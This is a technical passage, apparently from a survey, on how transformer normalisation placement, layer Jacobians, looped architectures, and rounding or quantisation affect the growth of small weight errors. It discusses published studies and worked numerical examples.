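In the last row the error is as long as the vector and turns it by 45 degrees, so the first-order estimate fails and is too high. The estimate can also be too low. An error of 0.11 that points from $x$ straight back through the origin reverses the vector and moves the output by 2, although the estimate predicts no change.

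Normalisation removes only the part of a small error that is parallel to the vector. For a random error in 4,096 dimensions, that part is on average 1/4,096 of the error's squared length. LayerNorm also removes the part that shifts all coordinates equally, which is on average another 1/4,096. The rest stays the same size relative to the vector, so a perpendicular error of 0.1 on a vector of length 10 is 1 per cent both before and after normalisation.

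### Three places for the normaliser

Peri-LN, a third placement besides Post-LN and Pre-LN, normalises both the input and the output of each module. OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use it, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

In the table, $\operatorname{Norm}(x) = x/\lVert x\rVert$, $J$ is the derivative of the module $f$ at its input, and $P$ is the projection from the attention flow. The vector $u$ is the direction of $x$, $v$ is the direction of the module output $f(u)$, and $w$ is the direction of $y = x + f(x)$.

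| Placement | Update | Response to a small change in $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | $\operatorname{Norm}(x + f(x))$ | $P_w(I+J)/\lVert y\rVert$ |
| Pre-LN | $x + f(\operatorname{Norm}(x))$ | $I + JP_u/\lVert x\rVert$ |
| Peri-LN | $x + \operatorname{Norm}(f(\operatorname{Norm}(x)))$ | $I + P_vJP_u/(\lVert f(u)\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert)$ |

Post-LN divides the whole change by the length of the sum of the hidden state and the module's output. Pre-LN passes the change on intact and adds the module's response, which gets weaker as the hidden state gets longer. Peri-LN also divides that response by the length of the module's output. Multiplying a module's output matrix by 10 therefore makes its response to a change ten times as large under Pre-LN but leaves it the same under Peri-LN.

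### How large the states can become

Kan and colleagues ask how large hidden states become in a fully trained model. They treat training as an optimal control problem, which means steering a system to minimise a chosen quantity. Here, the steering is the change each module adds, and the only quantity minimised is the loss after the last layer.

The argument works backwards from that last layer. For each layer and each state, let the value function be the lowest loss that the remaining layers can still reach. Let $p$ be the direction in which this function falls fastest. The conditions for an optimum contain the quantity

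$$H(p) = \sup_{V} \langle p, V\rangle,$$

where $V$ ranges over all the changes a module may add. Under Pre-LN nothing limits the size of $V$. Doubling $V$ doubles the product, so $H$ is infinite, and Kan and colleagues conclude that training has solutions with arbitrarily large changes. Under Peri-LN $V$ must lie on an ellipsoid, because the output normaliser puts it there. The largest value then exists, and exactly one $V$ attains it.

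The argument relies on a heavily idealised version of training. The optimisation is over the changes themselves instead of the weights, and the best path can be chosen separately for each input, while a real model has to use the same weights for every input. The argument also assumes that training reaches an optimum. Even if it does, and arbitrarily large solutions exist, training may not find one, because moderate solutions to the same problem may have an equally low loss.

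Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, makes the optimum well defined. For Pre-LN with weight decay, Kan and colleagues prove that the average absolute value of the coordinates after $N$ blocks is at most a constant times $(1+C)^N$, where $C$ depends on the strength of the decay. The proof covers only attention, and $C$ contains $1/\|x\|$, where $x$ is the token vector with the smallest norm.

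That factor makes the bound much too large. With a normalised input and bounded weights, a module's output has length at most $a$, so the module increases the state's length from $\|x\|$ to at most $\|x\| + a$. This is a growth factor of at most $1 + a/\|x\|$, which gets closer to 1 as the state grows. If the weights of all layers stay below a common limit, Pre-LN states therefore also grow at most linearly with depth. With $a = 1$ and a starting length of 1, the length after 96 modules is at most 97, whereas applying the initial growth factor 96 times gives $(1+1)^{96}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. Kan and colleagues cite reports of exponential growth in trained Pre-LN models, which would require the module outputs to get larger from layer to layer. In their own largest model, growth stayed below the exponential bound.

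For Peri-LN they prove linear growth directly. Each module adds a vector of length at most $\sqrt d\,(\gamma_{\max} + b_{\max})$, where $\gamma_{\max}$ and $b_{\max}$ are the largest scale and shift in any output normaliser. With two modules per block, the average absolute coordinate grows by at most $2(\gamma_{\max}+b_{\max})$ per block. This bound holds for any weights, trained or not, and its proof needs no control theory. The two placements differ mainly in the slope, which depends on all the weights under Pre-LN but only on the output normalisers under Peri-LN.

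Kan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of 124 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters on a web-text dataset of about 9 billion tokens. In five short runs of the smallest model, Pre-LN training diverged once with weight decay and three times without it. Peri-LN never diverged, even though the training settings had been tuned for Pre-LN. In longer runs, the smallest model reached a validation loss of 5.43 with Pre-LN and 3.12 with Peri-LN. The losses were almost the same at 774 million parameters (2.90 with Pre-LN, 2.91 with Peri-LN) and at 1.5 billion (2.88 and 2.89). Multiplying every module's output by 0.1 lowered the smallest Pre-LN model's loss to 3.13 and slowed the growth of its hidden states.

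These experiments test whether training succeeds and do not perturb the weights of a finished model. The growth theorems bound only the size of the states. One theorem does compare two prompts under Peri-LN. It uses the fact that two outputs of the same normaliser are at most $2\sqrt d\,\gamma_{\max}$ apart per token. Over $N$ blocks this adds $4N\sqrt d\,\gamma_{\max}$ to the bound for each token, even if the prompts are identical. The same calculation for two copies with different weights would give the same bound for a weight error of one millionth as for unrelated weights.

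### Long states weaken the amplification

Pre-LN's response in the table gives a better bound. If a module has Lipschitz constant $K$ on normalised inputs, it multiplies an existing error by at most about $1 + K/\|x\|$, as long as the error is small compared with the state.

How fast the states grow makes an enormous difference. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, cite evidence that lengths grow like the square root of depth in randomly initialised models, and they prove linear growth for tokens that already point in nearly the same direction. With $K = 1$, the factors over 96 modules multiply to at most

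- $8 \times 10^{28}$ if the length stays at 1,
- about 10 million if the length at module $\ell$ is $\sqrt\ell$,
- 97 if it is $\ell$.

The final normaliser then divides by the length of the last hidden state. In the linear case this length is 96, so the error in the hidden state's direction is about as large as it was at the start. However, the exponent depends on $K$, and with $K = 2$ the factor of 97 becomes 4,753.

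Linearly growing states therefore have the same effect as weights that shrink like $1/\ell$, including the drawback that late modules do little. Karagodin and colleagues connect this to findings that the deep layers of large language models change their input very little, and that engineers can remove many of them with little loss of performance.

### Why Post-LN looks stable and trains badly

In the sphere models, which describe Post-LN, normalisation looks helpful because the states cannot grow and tokens contract towards clusters. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (Burger, Kabri and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a special case the tokens' motion is a gradient flow, which means it follows the slope of an interaction energy. But engineers largely gave up Post-LN because deep models that use it are hard to train.

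Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, explains the difficulty by multiplying the layer responses. Writing $J_\ell$ for the module's response including its input normaliser, Pre-LN gives

$$\prod_\ell (I + J_\ell) = I + \sum_\ell J_\ell + \text{products of several } J_\ell.$$

The identity matrix carries a change from any layer directly to the end. The Post-LN product has no such term, because every path passes through every normaliser. Emadi argues that, along some directions, the normalisers' contraction compounds exponentially with depth.

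The lost directions explain little of this. In a model with 36 layers and 1,280 coordinates, 72 normalisers remove at most 73 directions from the direct path. The division by length has a much stronger effect. If each module's output is as long as the state and at right angles to it, their sum is $\sqrt2$ times as long as the state, and dividing by that length multiplies the change carried by the direct path by 0.71. After 72 modules, $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ of the original change remains on the direct path. The modules' response to the change can offset this loss, so the total change need not shrink that much.

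Training uses the same product in reverse. To adjust an early layer, the training algorithm computes how a small change there would affect the loss. If later layers damp that change almost to nothing, the early layer gets almost no signal. The damping that protects a Post-LN model from early errors therefore also prevents it from learning.

Altafini's two factors for layers near consensus showed that the damping is selective. All the shrinking of differences between tokens comes from dividing by the length of the sum, $1 + \eta\lambda_1$. When all tokens turn together, the attention module's response offsets part of the effect of this division, or all of it if $V = I$.

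Emadi tested the theory on GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters and 36 layers, with three runs each for Pre-LN and Post-LN. Post-LN gradients nearly vanished in layers 1 to 30 and rose sharply at the output, while Pre-LN gradients varied smoothly. The final losses were 51.45 for Pre-LN and 61.15 for Post-LN. These cannot be per-token averages, since uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. If they are sums over the 16 small batches in each training step, they correspond to losses of about 3.2 and 3.8 per token.

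The runs lasted only 5,000 steps and used about 330 million tokens in total, less than half a token per parameter. Because gradients in those Post-LN layers were near zero, small weight errors there would hardly have changed the loss. But the layers had also learned little, so this tolerance has no practical value.

### Normalised inputs do not make attention insensitive

Emadi also calculates exactly how strongly softmax responds to its scores. For attention shares $p$, define

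$$\theta(p) = 4\max_S\, p(S)\,\big(1-p(S)\big),$$

where $S$ is any group of tokens and $p(S)$ is its total share. If every score changes by at most a small $\delta$, the absolute changes in the shares add up to at most $\beta\,\theta(p)\,\delta$ to first order, and some change in the scores reaches this limit. The factor is 0 if one token receives all the attention and 1 if some group receives exactly half. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.36, while 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 give 1.

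Emadi measured $\theta(p) \approx 1$ throughout training for both placements, although one might expect attention to become more selective, and so less sensitive, during training. The plot for individual layers shows the 95th percentile of the sampled values, so a typical attention pattern may be less sensitive than this suggests.

In the resulting bound for a whole attention module, the term from changes in attention shares grows with the square of the input vectors' norm and with the product of the norms of the four attention matrices. A normaliser limits the norm of the inputs but not the norms of the matrices, whose product roughly tripled during training in both designs.

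### How placement sets the speed of clustering

Karagodin and colleagues put the placements into one equation by following only the direction $\theta_j$ of each token. Let $r_j$ be the token's length and $a_j$ the attention output computed from the directions. Then

$$\dot\theta_j = \frac{1}{s_j}\,P_{\theta_j}a_j, \qquad s_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{Post-LN}\\ r_j & \text{Pre-LN}\\ r_j\,\|a_j\| & \text{Peri-LN.}\end{cases}$$

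The factor $1/r_j$ comes from the derivative of $x/\|x\|$. All three placements pull a token in the same direction, but at different speeds.

When tokens are near a single cluster and $V = I$, the distances between them shrink exponentially with depth $t$ under Post-LN, but only as a power of depth under Pre-LN and Peri-LN, because the tokens grow in length. If the tokens start with length 1, the distances shrink roughly like $e^{-t}$ under Post-LN and like $1/(1+t)$ under the other two. At $t = 10$, this leaves 0.005 per cent of the original distance under Post-LN and 9 per cent under Pre-LN and Peri-LN. The general proof requires tokens to be at most 0.008 degrees apart for $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 1$, and the model leaves out feed-forward layers.

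Karagodin and colleagues do not study weight errors, but their equation shows what happens to the earlier example of a cluster that rotates because of an antisymmetric error in $V$. Under Post-LN an error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ turned it by 5.5 degrees at $t = 96$. Under Pre-LN the cluster's length is $1 + t$, so the total turn is

$$\int_0^t \frac{\varepsilon}{1+s}\,ds = \varepsilon\ln(1+t),$$

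or 0.26 degrees at the same depth. The error still has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that this hardly matters in a real stack.

Pre-LN also slows the separation at a basin boundary. In the example with $V = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.5)$ and a cluster starting at 90.5 degrees, the two copies are nearly on opposite sides by $t = 24$ under Post-LN. Under Pre-LN, again with a starting length of 1, they are only about 49 degrees apart at $t = 96$. Each copy still goes the same way as under Post-LN.

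In the first layers, tokens move faster under Peri-LN than under Pre-LN. Unrelated tokens in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, so an even average of 1,024 of them is about 1/32 as long as a single token. Peri-LN's output normaliser stretches this average to full length, which makes the tokens move about 32 times as far. Karagodin and colleagues consider this an advantage because the early layers accomplish more.

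The stretching can also amplify errors. Suppose a wrong bias in an earlier layer shifts all normalised tokens by 0.01 in the same direction. The average also shifts by 0.01, which is about a third of its length, so its direction after normalisation is off by up to 0.3. An error in the value matrix is less dangerous here because it acts on the short average itself. A 1 per cent error in that matrix remains about 1 per cent after normalisation.

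### Division by almost nothing

A normaliser amplifies errors most when its input has almost no variance. With two coordinates and $\kappa = 0$, LayerNorm without learned factors has only two possible outputs, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, depending on which coordinate is larger. If the coordinates differ by one billionth, a weight error of about that size can reverse the output. With $\kappa = 10^{-5}$, the outputs before and after the reversal are both close to zero, so the reversal is harmless.

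*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference for transformers that answer yes or no to strings of bits. As long as $\kappa$ stays above some positive number, the output is uniformly Lipschitz in the weights. If $\kappa = 0$ and the variance can approach zero, the Lipschitz constant of a single layer has no upper limit.

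This unlimited sensitivity lets a transformer compute functions that it otherwise could not. One is parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of ones, so flipping any bit changes the answer. Kövér and colleagues show that the weights that compute such functions form a set of volume zero in the space of weights, so a transformer with random initial weights almost surely does not compute them.

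The same fact applies to weight errors. If we start from weights that compute parity at every length and add random noise with a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the new weights no longer compute parity at every length, however small the noise. The perturbed model then fails on some sufficiently long strings, although it may still answer correctly at any given length.

Practical models keep $\kappa$ positive, which limits how much a normaliser can enlarge a small error. For $\kappa = 10^{-5}$ and scale factors of 1, the factor is at most 316. The placement of the normaliser determines which vectors come close to this limit. Under Post-LN, they are those for which a module's output nearly cancels the state, and under Peri-LN, they are module outputs that are almost zero. Pre-LN normalises only the hidden state, which usually gets longer with depth. Emadi's worst-case bound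 for a Post-LN layer contains the square of 316, about 100,000, so a uniform Lipschitz constant exists but is far too large to be informative.

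## Sensitivity measured inside trained models

Most worst-case constants derived from weight norms are too large to be informative about a real network. Anyone with a model's weights can instead measure how much its layers amplify a small difference on actual text.

### From one layer to a growth rate

A layer's Jacobian $J_\ell$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of its output with respect to its input. If the hidden state entering the layer changes by a small vector $\delta$, the hidden state leaving it changes by $J_\ell\,\delta$ to first order. The singular values of $J_\ell$ are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks differences along a set of perpendicular directions. Its eigenvalues describe how differences grow or shrink in the long run if the same matrix is applied repeatedly.

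In an ordinary stack the matrix changes from layer to layer, so the eigenvalues of single layers do not determine the growth. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 2 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices $A$ and $A^{\top}$ both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue. Ten layers with Jacobian $A$ shrink every difference to at most about 4 per cent of its original size, but ten layers that alternate between $A^{\top}$ and $A$ can enlarge a difference by a factor of 1,817.

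The singular values of single layers can also overstate how much differences grow across many layers. A layer that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has a largest singular value of 2, as does a layer that halves the first and doubles the second. Ten layers alternating between the two leave every difference unchanged, but the product of their largest singular values is 1,024.

We therefore need the product $P = J_N \cdots J_1$. If $s_i$ are its singular values, the finite-time Lyapunov exponents are

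$$\lambda_i = \frac1N \ln s_i.$$

For the alternating layers above, the largest exponent is 0.75 per layer. Textbooks define Lyapunov exponents in the limit of infinite time, but Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that a forward pass has only 6 to about 100 steps, so only the finite-time version applies. The sign of an exponent is then less informative than usual. For example, an exponent of 0.05 per layer enlarges a difference 5-fold over 32 layers and 122-fold over 96.

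A weight error also adds a new shift at every layer, and the Jacobians of the later layers multiply that shift. The studies below measure those Jacobians, but not how large a shift a given weight change causes.

### Full Jacobians of three language models

The complete state of a transformer is very large. *Neural ODE Transformers* (Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1,000 tokens with 768 coordinates each, or 768,000 in total, and describes the full Lyapunov spectrum as computationally infeasible for its model.

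In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) made the problem manageable by looking at one token at a time. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which each have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per token, and Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers and 2,560 coordinates. For each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, they recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. They fed each state alone into a copy of the corresponding layer and computed that layer's full Jacobian by automatic differentiation.

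This shortcut processes each token on its own, so the token gives itself an attention share of exactly 1, whatever the query and key matrices are. The measured Jacobians therefore include the response of the value matrices, the feed-forward layers and the normalisers, but omit any response through the attention scores and any errors from other tokens.

About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, each describing a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers carry information through rotating modes. The percentage alone is weak evidence for this, because almost 99 per cent of the eigenvalues of a 4,096-dimensional matrix of random Gaussian numbers are also complex, with only about 51 real ones on average.

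A more telling measure compares the 64 directions to which a layer responds most strongly with the 64 directions in which it produces its largest changes. This self-alignment is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions. In Llama it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. The averages for the three models, together with the effective rank explained below, are:

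| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Effective rank of the whole stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 5.9 |

Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a change from rotation-dominated early layers to nearly symmetric late ones. The early layers move differences into new directions but also stretch them very unevenly, so they are not strict rotations, which preserve all lengths. In Llama's first five layers, the largest singular value is about a million times the smallest. This ratio falls to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers and rises again to between 100,000 and a million in the late ones.

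The late layers look symmetric mainly because the residual connection passes the old state on unchanged. Without this pass-through, Llama's self-alignment stays below about 0.20 at every depth. The ratio of the norm of the module response $J_\ell - I$ to that of the Jacobian falls from 0.963 to 0.518 as depth increases. This is expected under Pre-LN if hidden states get longer with depth, since the normaliser divides the response by their length.

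### The bottleneck

To measure how the whole stack changes a small difference, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layers' Jacobians and calculated the effective rank of the product. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares $s_i^2/\sum_j s_j^2$, and it estimates how many directions carry most of the response. In Llama it falls from 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for all 32 layers. A small difference in the first hidden state therefore affects the last one mainly along about seven of 4,096 directions.

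Training creates much of this bottleneck. In OLMo, the effective rank of the whole stack falls from 326 before training to 42 afterwards, a factor of about 8. The calculation keeps only the 512 strongest directions, which limits the untrained value, so the true reduction may be larger.

A low effective rank means that errors end up mostly in a few directions, but they need not shrink. For example, a product that enlarges one direction 1,000-fold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of 1.06, yet it makes no error smaller.

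For errors in random directions, however, a low effective rank narrows the range. With an effective rank of 6.7, the typical growth of a difference in a random direction is at least 24 times smaller than the worst-case growth. This reduction does not apply to an error along one of the few sensitive directions.

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether the eigenvalues could explain the bottleneck. A Schur decomposition writes each Jacobian as $Q(\Lambda + N)Q^*$, where $Q$ is unitary, $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues and $N$ holds the part that the eigenvalues miss. Removing $N$ from every layer raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling $N$ lowered it to 2.5. Results were similar in the other two trained models. Restoring $N$ increased the norm of the product by several orders of magnitude. Much of the amplification in these products therefore comes from $N$, which the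 eigenvalues do not show, as in the example with $A$ and $A^{\top}$.

The decomposition used each layer's Jacobian averaged over the 1,000 passages, and averaging can hide growth. For example, if a layer rotates differences by 60 degrees one way for half of the passages and 60 degrees the other way for the rest, its average Jacobian halves every difference, even though the layer itself does not change their size.

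*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar narrowing with depth by a different method, freezing each nonlinearity at its current value. The frozen map reproduces the model's output exactly but does not show how the output responds to a perturbation, so this result supports the finding only indirectly. No Jacobian spectra of closed frontier models appear to have been published, and outsiders cannot compute them without the weights.

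### Before and after training

Earlier work on sensitivity mostly concerned networks with random weights. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) showed that plain feed-forward networks have an ordered phase, in which nearby inputs converge from layer to layer, and a chaotic phase, in which they separate. The phase depends on the size of the random weights and biases. The paper calls the chaos transient because the networks have finite depth.

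*Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) extends this to transformers with attention, feed-forward layers and residual connections. In the ordered phase, all tokens collapse onto a line, while in the chaotic phase they repel one another until every pair is separated by the same angle. In both phases, the tokens lose the arrangement that distinguished one prompt from another.

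The theory has two exponents, one for the angles between tokens and one for the growth of gradients. Their values before training predicted the final test loss well, and the loss was lowest when both were zero. The exponents therefore help engineers choose initial weights. They are much less informative about the finished model, because training thoroughly changes the Jacobians. In untrained OLMo, nearly all eigenvalues beyond the first layer are close to 1, and the uneven early layers and most of the bottleneck appear only during training. Farid likewise found that training makes each layer of Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, stretch perturbations more.

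In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) calculated Jacobians on real prompts for more than 30 trained language models. They left out the residual pass-through but included the effect of one token on another. Different layers of a trained model tend to share their strongest input directions and their strongest output directions. In Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, this coupling grew throughout training and became strongest between neighbouring layers.

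The later measurements suggest that coupling does not make errors grow exponentially. Fernando and Guitchounts found little more overlap than chance between the directions one layer writes to most strongly and the directions the next layer responds to most. Farid reports that in Pythia, the directions stretched by consecutive layers become less aligned as training proceeds.

These findings are compatible. Suppose every layer reads along direction $a$ and adds the result along a perpendicular direction $b$, so that its Jacobian is $I + ba^{\top}$. The layers are perfectly coupled, but none of them reads what an earlier one added. Over 32 layers, a difference grows at most about 32-fold, whereas the product of the layers' largest singular values, 1.62 each, is almost 5 million. If each layer instead added the result along $a$, a difference along $a$ would double at every layer and grow by a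 factor of 4 billion.

Aubry and colleagues also found that the length of the hidden states grows exponentially with depth in most of the trained models. This growth weakens the damping that linearly growing states provide under Pre-LN, because modules whose outputs grow in proportion to the state probably also become more sensitive.

### Do the layers follow a differential equation?

The continuous-depth model needs small steps and similar weights in neighbouring layers. If the steps were small, the module response would be a small part of the Jacobian. In Llama, the ratio is 0.963 in the earliest layers, so the module response is nearly all of the Jacobian there, and even 0.518 is far from small. By this measure, the continuous-depth model fits untrained OLMo, whose layers are close to the identity, better than it fits any of the trained models.

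The trajectories also turn more than one would expect from small, smooth steps. Aubry and colleagues scaled every layer's step to length 1, then divided the number of layers by the straight-line distance between the token's start and end points. A straight path scores 1, while steps at right angles to one another score the square root of the number of layers, or 5.7 for 32 layers. The average was 6.54 in untrained models and 4.25 in trained ones, so training straightens the paths, but they still turn a great deal. A smooth path that curls could also score high, so the score does not rule out a differential equation.

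Tong and colleagues built a language model that is a differential equation by design. Small neural networks generate all its attention and feed-forward weights as smooth functions of depth. This smoothness evidently does not prevent good language modelling. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.43, against 15.64 for a conventional GPT-large. At the size of a one-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 9.68 and 10.17.

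However, ordinary training does not seem to produce smooth weights. Tong and colleagues examined conventional transformers and found no clear pattern from layer to layer in the eigenvalues of the attention matrices. Farid notes that whether a trained residual network approaches a differential equation as it gets deeper depends on its initialisation and on the scaling of the module outputs.

The evidence is worse for the theorems that assume the same weights at every depth. On text from Wikipedia, a GPT-small with shared weights had a perplexity of 36.27, compared with 22.87 for the usual version. In the smooth model, the eigenvalues of the attention matrices grow with depth and peak near the last layers. When Tong and colleagues simulated 40 attention-only tokens in three dimensions, clusters formed with constant weights but not with weights that grow this way. The simulation is tiny, but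 in it, dropping just one assumption of the clustering theorems was enough to change the outcome.

### Looped models

Looped transformers apply the same block several times before they predict a token, so the horizon is the number of loops. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics*, presented at ICML in 2026, calculated the Lyapunov spectra of two such models. Ouro-1.4B, which normally runs four loops, is mildly chaotic, so nearby states slowly separate. In Huginn-0125, which can run 32 or more loops, differences between nearby states shrink in every direction.

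Both results come from a near-cancellation, in which some layers in the loop stretch differences strongly and others compress them almost as strongly. In Ouro, this happens across 25 sublayers. The late layers stretch some directions more than others, while RMS normalisation compresses all directions alike. In Huginn, almost all of the cancellation is between the adapter that feeds the prompt back in and the first block after it.

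For example, if one part of the loop stretches a difference by a factor of 20 and another compresses it by a factor of 19, the difference grows by 5 per cent per loop, or 23 per cent over four loops. A weight change that reduced the stretching by 6 per cent would make the loop contract instead. When stretching and compression nearly cancel, small weight errors could therefore change the sign of the exponent. In Huginn, at least, the balance seems robust, because the contracting regime appeared early in training and persisted through the later checkpoints, of eight examined, while the weights were still changing.

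*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) also found a difference between the two models, but its results suggest that the Ouro design alone does not explain it. Ouro-1.4B settled in only 10 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the prompts, and a variant called Ouro-1.4B-T in 40 to 62 per cent. The larger Ouro-2.6B settled in 93 to 96 per cent, close to Huginn's 98 to 99.

Mild chaos in the hidden states also need not change the model's predictions. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that Ouro's top-ranked token is the same after the third loop as after the fourth in 92 per cent of cases. But in *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a dataset published by an individual, Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on school mathematics problems peaks at the four loops used in training and is close to zero by loop 20, when the model falls into repetition. Chaos may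 contribute to this, but a model can also fail outside its trained depth because its hidden states drift away from those it encountered in training.

Huginn's attention keys also converge. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that their relative change from one loop to the next starts at 0.54, falls steadily to 0.044 between loops 16 and 17, and ends at 0.014. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) also found that the keys and values approach a fixed point, with the values converging more slowly.

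A contracting stack gradually forgets its prompt, as the one-dimensional model $\dot x = -cx + \theta$ showed. Huginn avoids this by adding the encoded prompt again at every loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found that a concept Huginn computes in its second or third loop remains readable through all sixteen, and that the re-injected prompt sustains it, rather than the recurrent state. The simplest version of such a loop is

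$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + e + \theta,$$

where $e$ is the prompt and $0 < a < 1$. If both copies start from the same state, a prompt difference $D$ and a weight error $\varepsilon$ grow by the same factor, $(1-a^k)/(1-a)$, over $k$ loops. Their ratio stays at $\varepsilon/D$ at every horizon, whereas in the model without re-injection the error grew exponentially relative to the remaining prompt difference.

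The fixed point still depends on the weights. If $x^* = f(x^*, \theta)$, differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{dx^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta},$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of one whole loop at the fixed point. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) warns that this sensitivity explodes when an eigenvalue of $J$ approaches 1. In the one-dimensional loop, the final shift is $\varepsilon/(1-a)$, which is $2\varepsilon$ for $a = 0.5$ and $100\varepsilon$ for $a = 0.99$. A slow loop does not reach its limit in practice, and with $a = 0.99$ the shift after 32 loops is about $27\varepsilon$.

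The relative change in Huginn's keys between consecutive loops shrinks by about 15 per cent per loop on average, measured from the first pair of loops to loops 16 and 17. As a rough estimate, if $a = 0.85$ described the whole state, a persistent weight error would move the fixed point by six or seven times the error it causes in a single loop. The fixed point would move further in directions that converge more slowly. A direct test would change Huginn's weights slightly and measure how far its fixed point moves.

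## Rounding, quantisation and fine-tuning as sources of error

In practice, the weight error $\varepsilon$ comes from low-precision arithmetic, from storing the weights on a coarse grid (quantisation) or from further training (fine-tuning). The sizes in this table come from calculations explained below.

| Source | Typical size | Structure | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) | 0.15% of a rounded vector | close to random, changes with the input | a new error at every rounding step in every layer |
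| 8-bit weights | 0.6% of the weights | close to random, fixed | arises once, then acts in every layer and on every token |
| 4-bit weights | 10% of the weights | close to random, fixed | as for 8-bit weights |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | depends on the training | a few directions chosen by training | arises once, then acts in every changed layer and on every token |

### Rounding in the arithmetic

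A computer rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number it can store. The standard model of this is

$$\mathrm{fl}(x \cdot y) = xy\,(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u,$$

where $u$ depends on the number format. It is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ for 32-bit numbers, 0.0005 for the 16-bit format FP16 and 0.004 for BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range but fewer digits.

Rounding in a matrix product is equivalent to an error in the weights. *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the classical result that the computed product of $A$ and $x$ equals $(A + \Delta A)x$ exactly, where each entry of $\Delta A$ is at most about $d\,u$ times the corresponding entry of $A$. Here $d$ is the length of $x$ and $u$ is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error from a single rounding. For $d = 4096$, $d\,u$ is about 0.025 per cent in 32-bit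 arithmetic. In pure BF16 arithmetic it would be 16, so the result gives no bound. However, $\Delta A$ depends on $x$, so no single set of changed weights reproduces the rounded model on every input.

Real systems avoid the worst rounding errors. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), large matrix multiplications in 16-bit inference usually take 16-bit inputs but add up the products in 32 bits. The important rounding then happens between multiplications. The paper's model rounds at ten such points per layer, including the queries, keys, values, attention weights and feed-forward activations, and it rounds the hidden state twice.

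A 32-layer model that rounds the hidden state twice per layer rounds it 64 times in total. A BF16 rounding typically changes a vector by about 0.15 per cent of its length. If the 64 errors point in independent directions and nothing amplifies them, they add up to about 1.2 per cent. If they all have the maximum size and the same direction, they add up to 25 per cent.

### An exponential bound and a much smaller median

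Budzinskiy and colleagues follow these errors through a Pre-LN transformer with one attention head and a causal mask. Their main theorem bounds the relative error in every coordinate of the output. For $N$ identical layers with RMS normalisation, the bound grows like

$$\left[\,9\chi\left(1 + 4\sqrt d\;\big\|\,|K|^{\top}|Q|\,\big\|\;\operatorname{cond}(K^{\top}Q)\right)\right]^{N}.$$

Here $|K|$ is $K$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value, $\operatorname{cond}$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, and $\chi \ge 1$ accounts for cancellation between terms.

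Even in the best case, with $K = Q = I$, $\chi = 1$ and $d = 4096$, the base is 2,313 per layer. For 1,000 tokens and a feed-forward layer of the usual width, the bound in 64-bit arithmetic is 0.02 after three layers and 46 after four. Budzinskiy and colleagues say that they generously overestimate the base.

The bound is more useful as a guide to which weights matter. It identifies the key-query product $K^{\top}Q$ as important because of both its size and its condition number, and the paper recommends computing attention scores and softmax in higher precision. The condition number may matter in the bound only because the proof measures the error in each score relative to that score. This relative error can be large when a score is near zero, but softmax responds to absolute changes, so a sharper analysis could probably remove the condition number.

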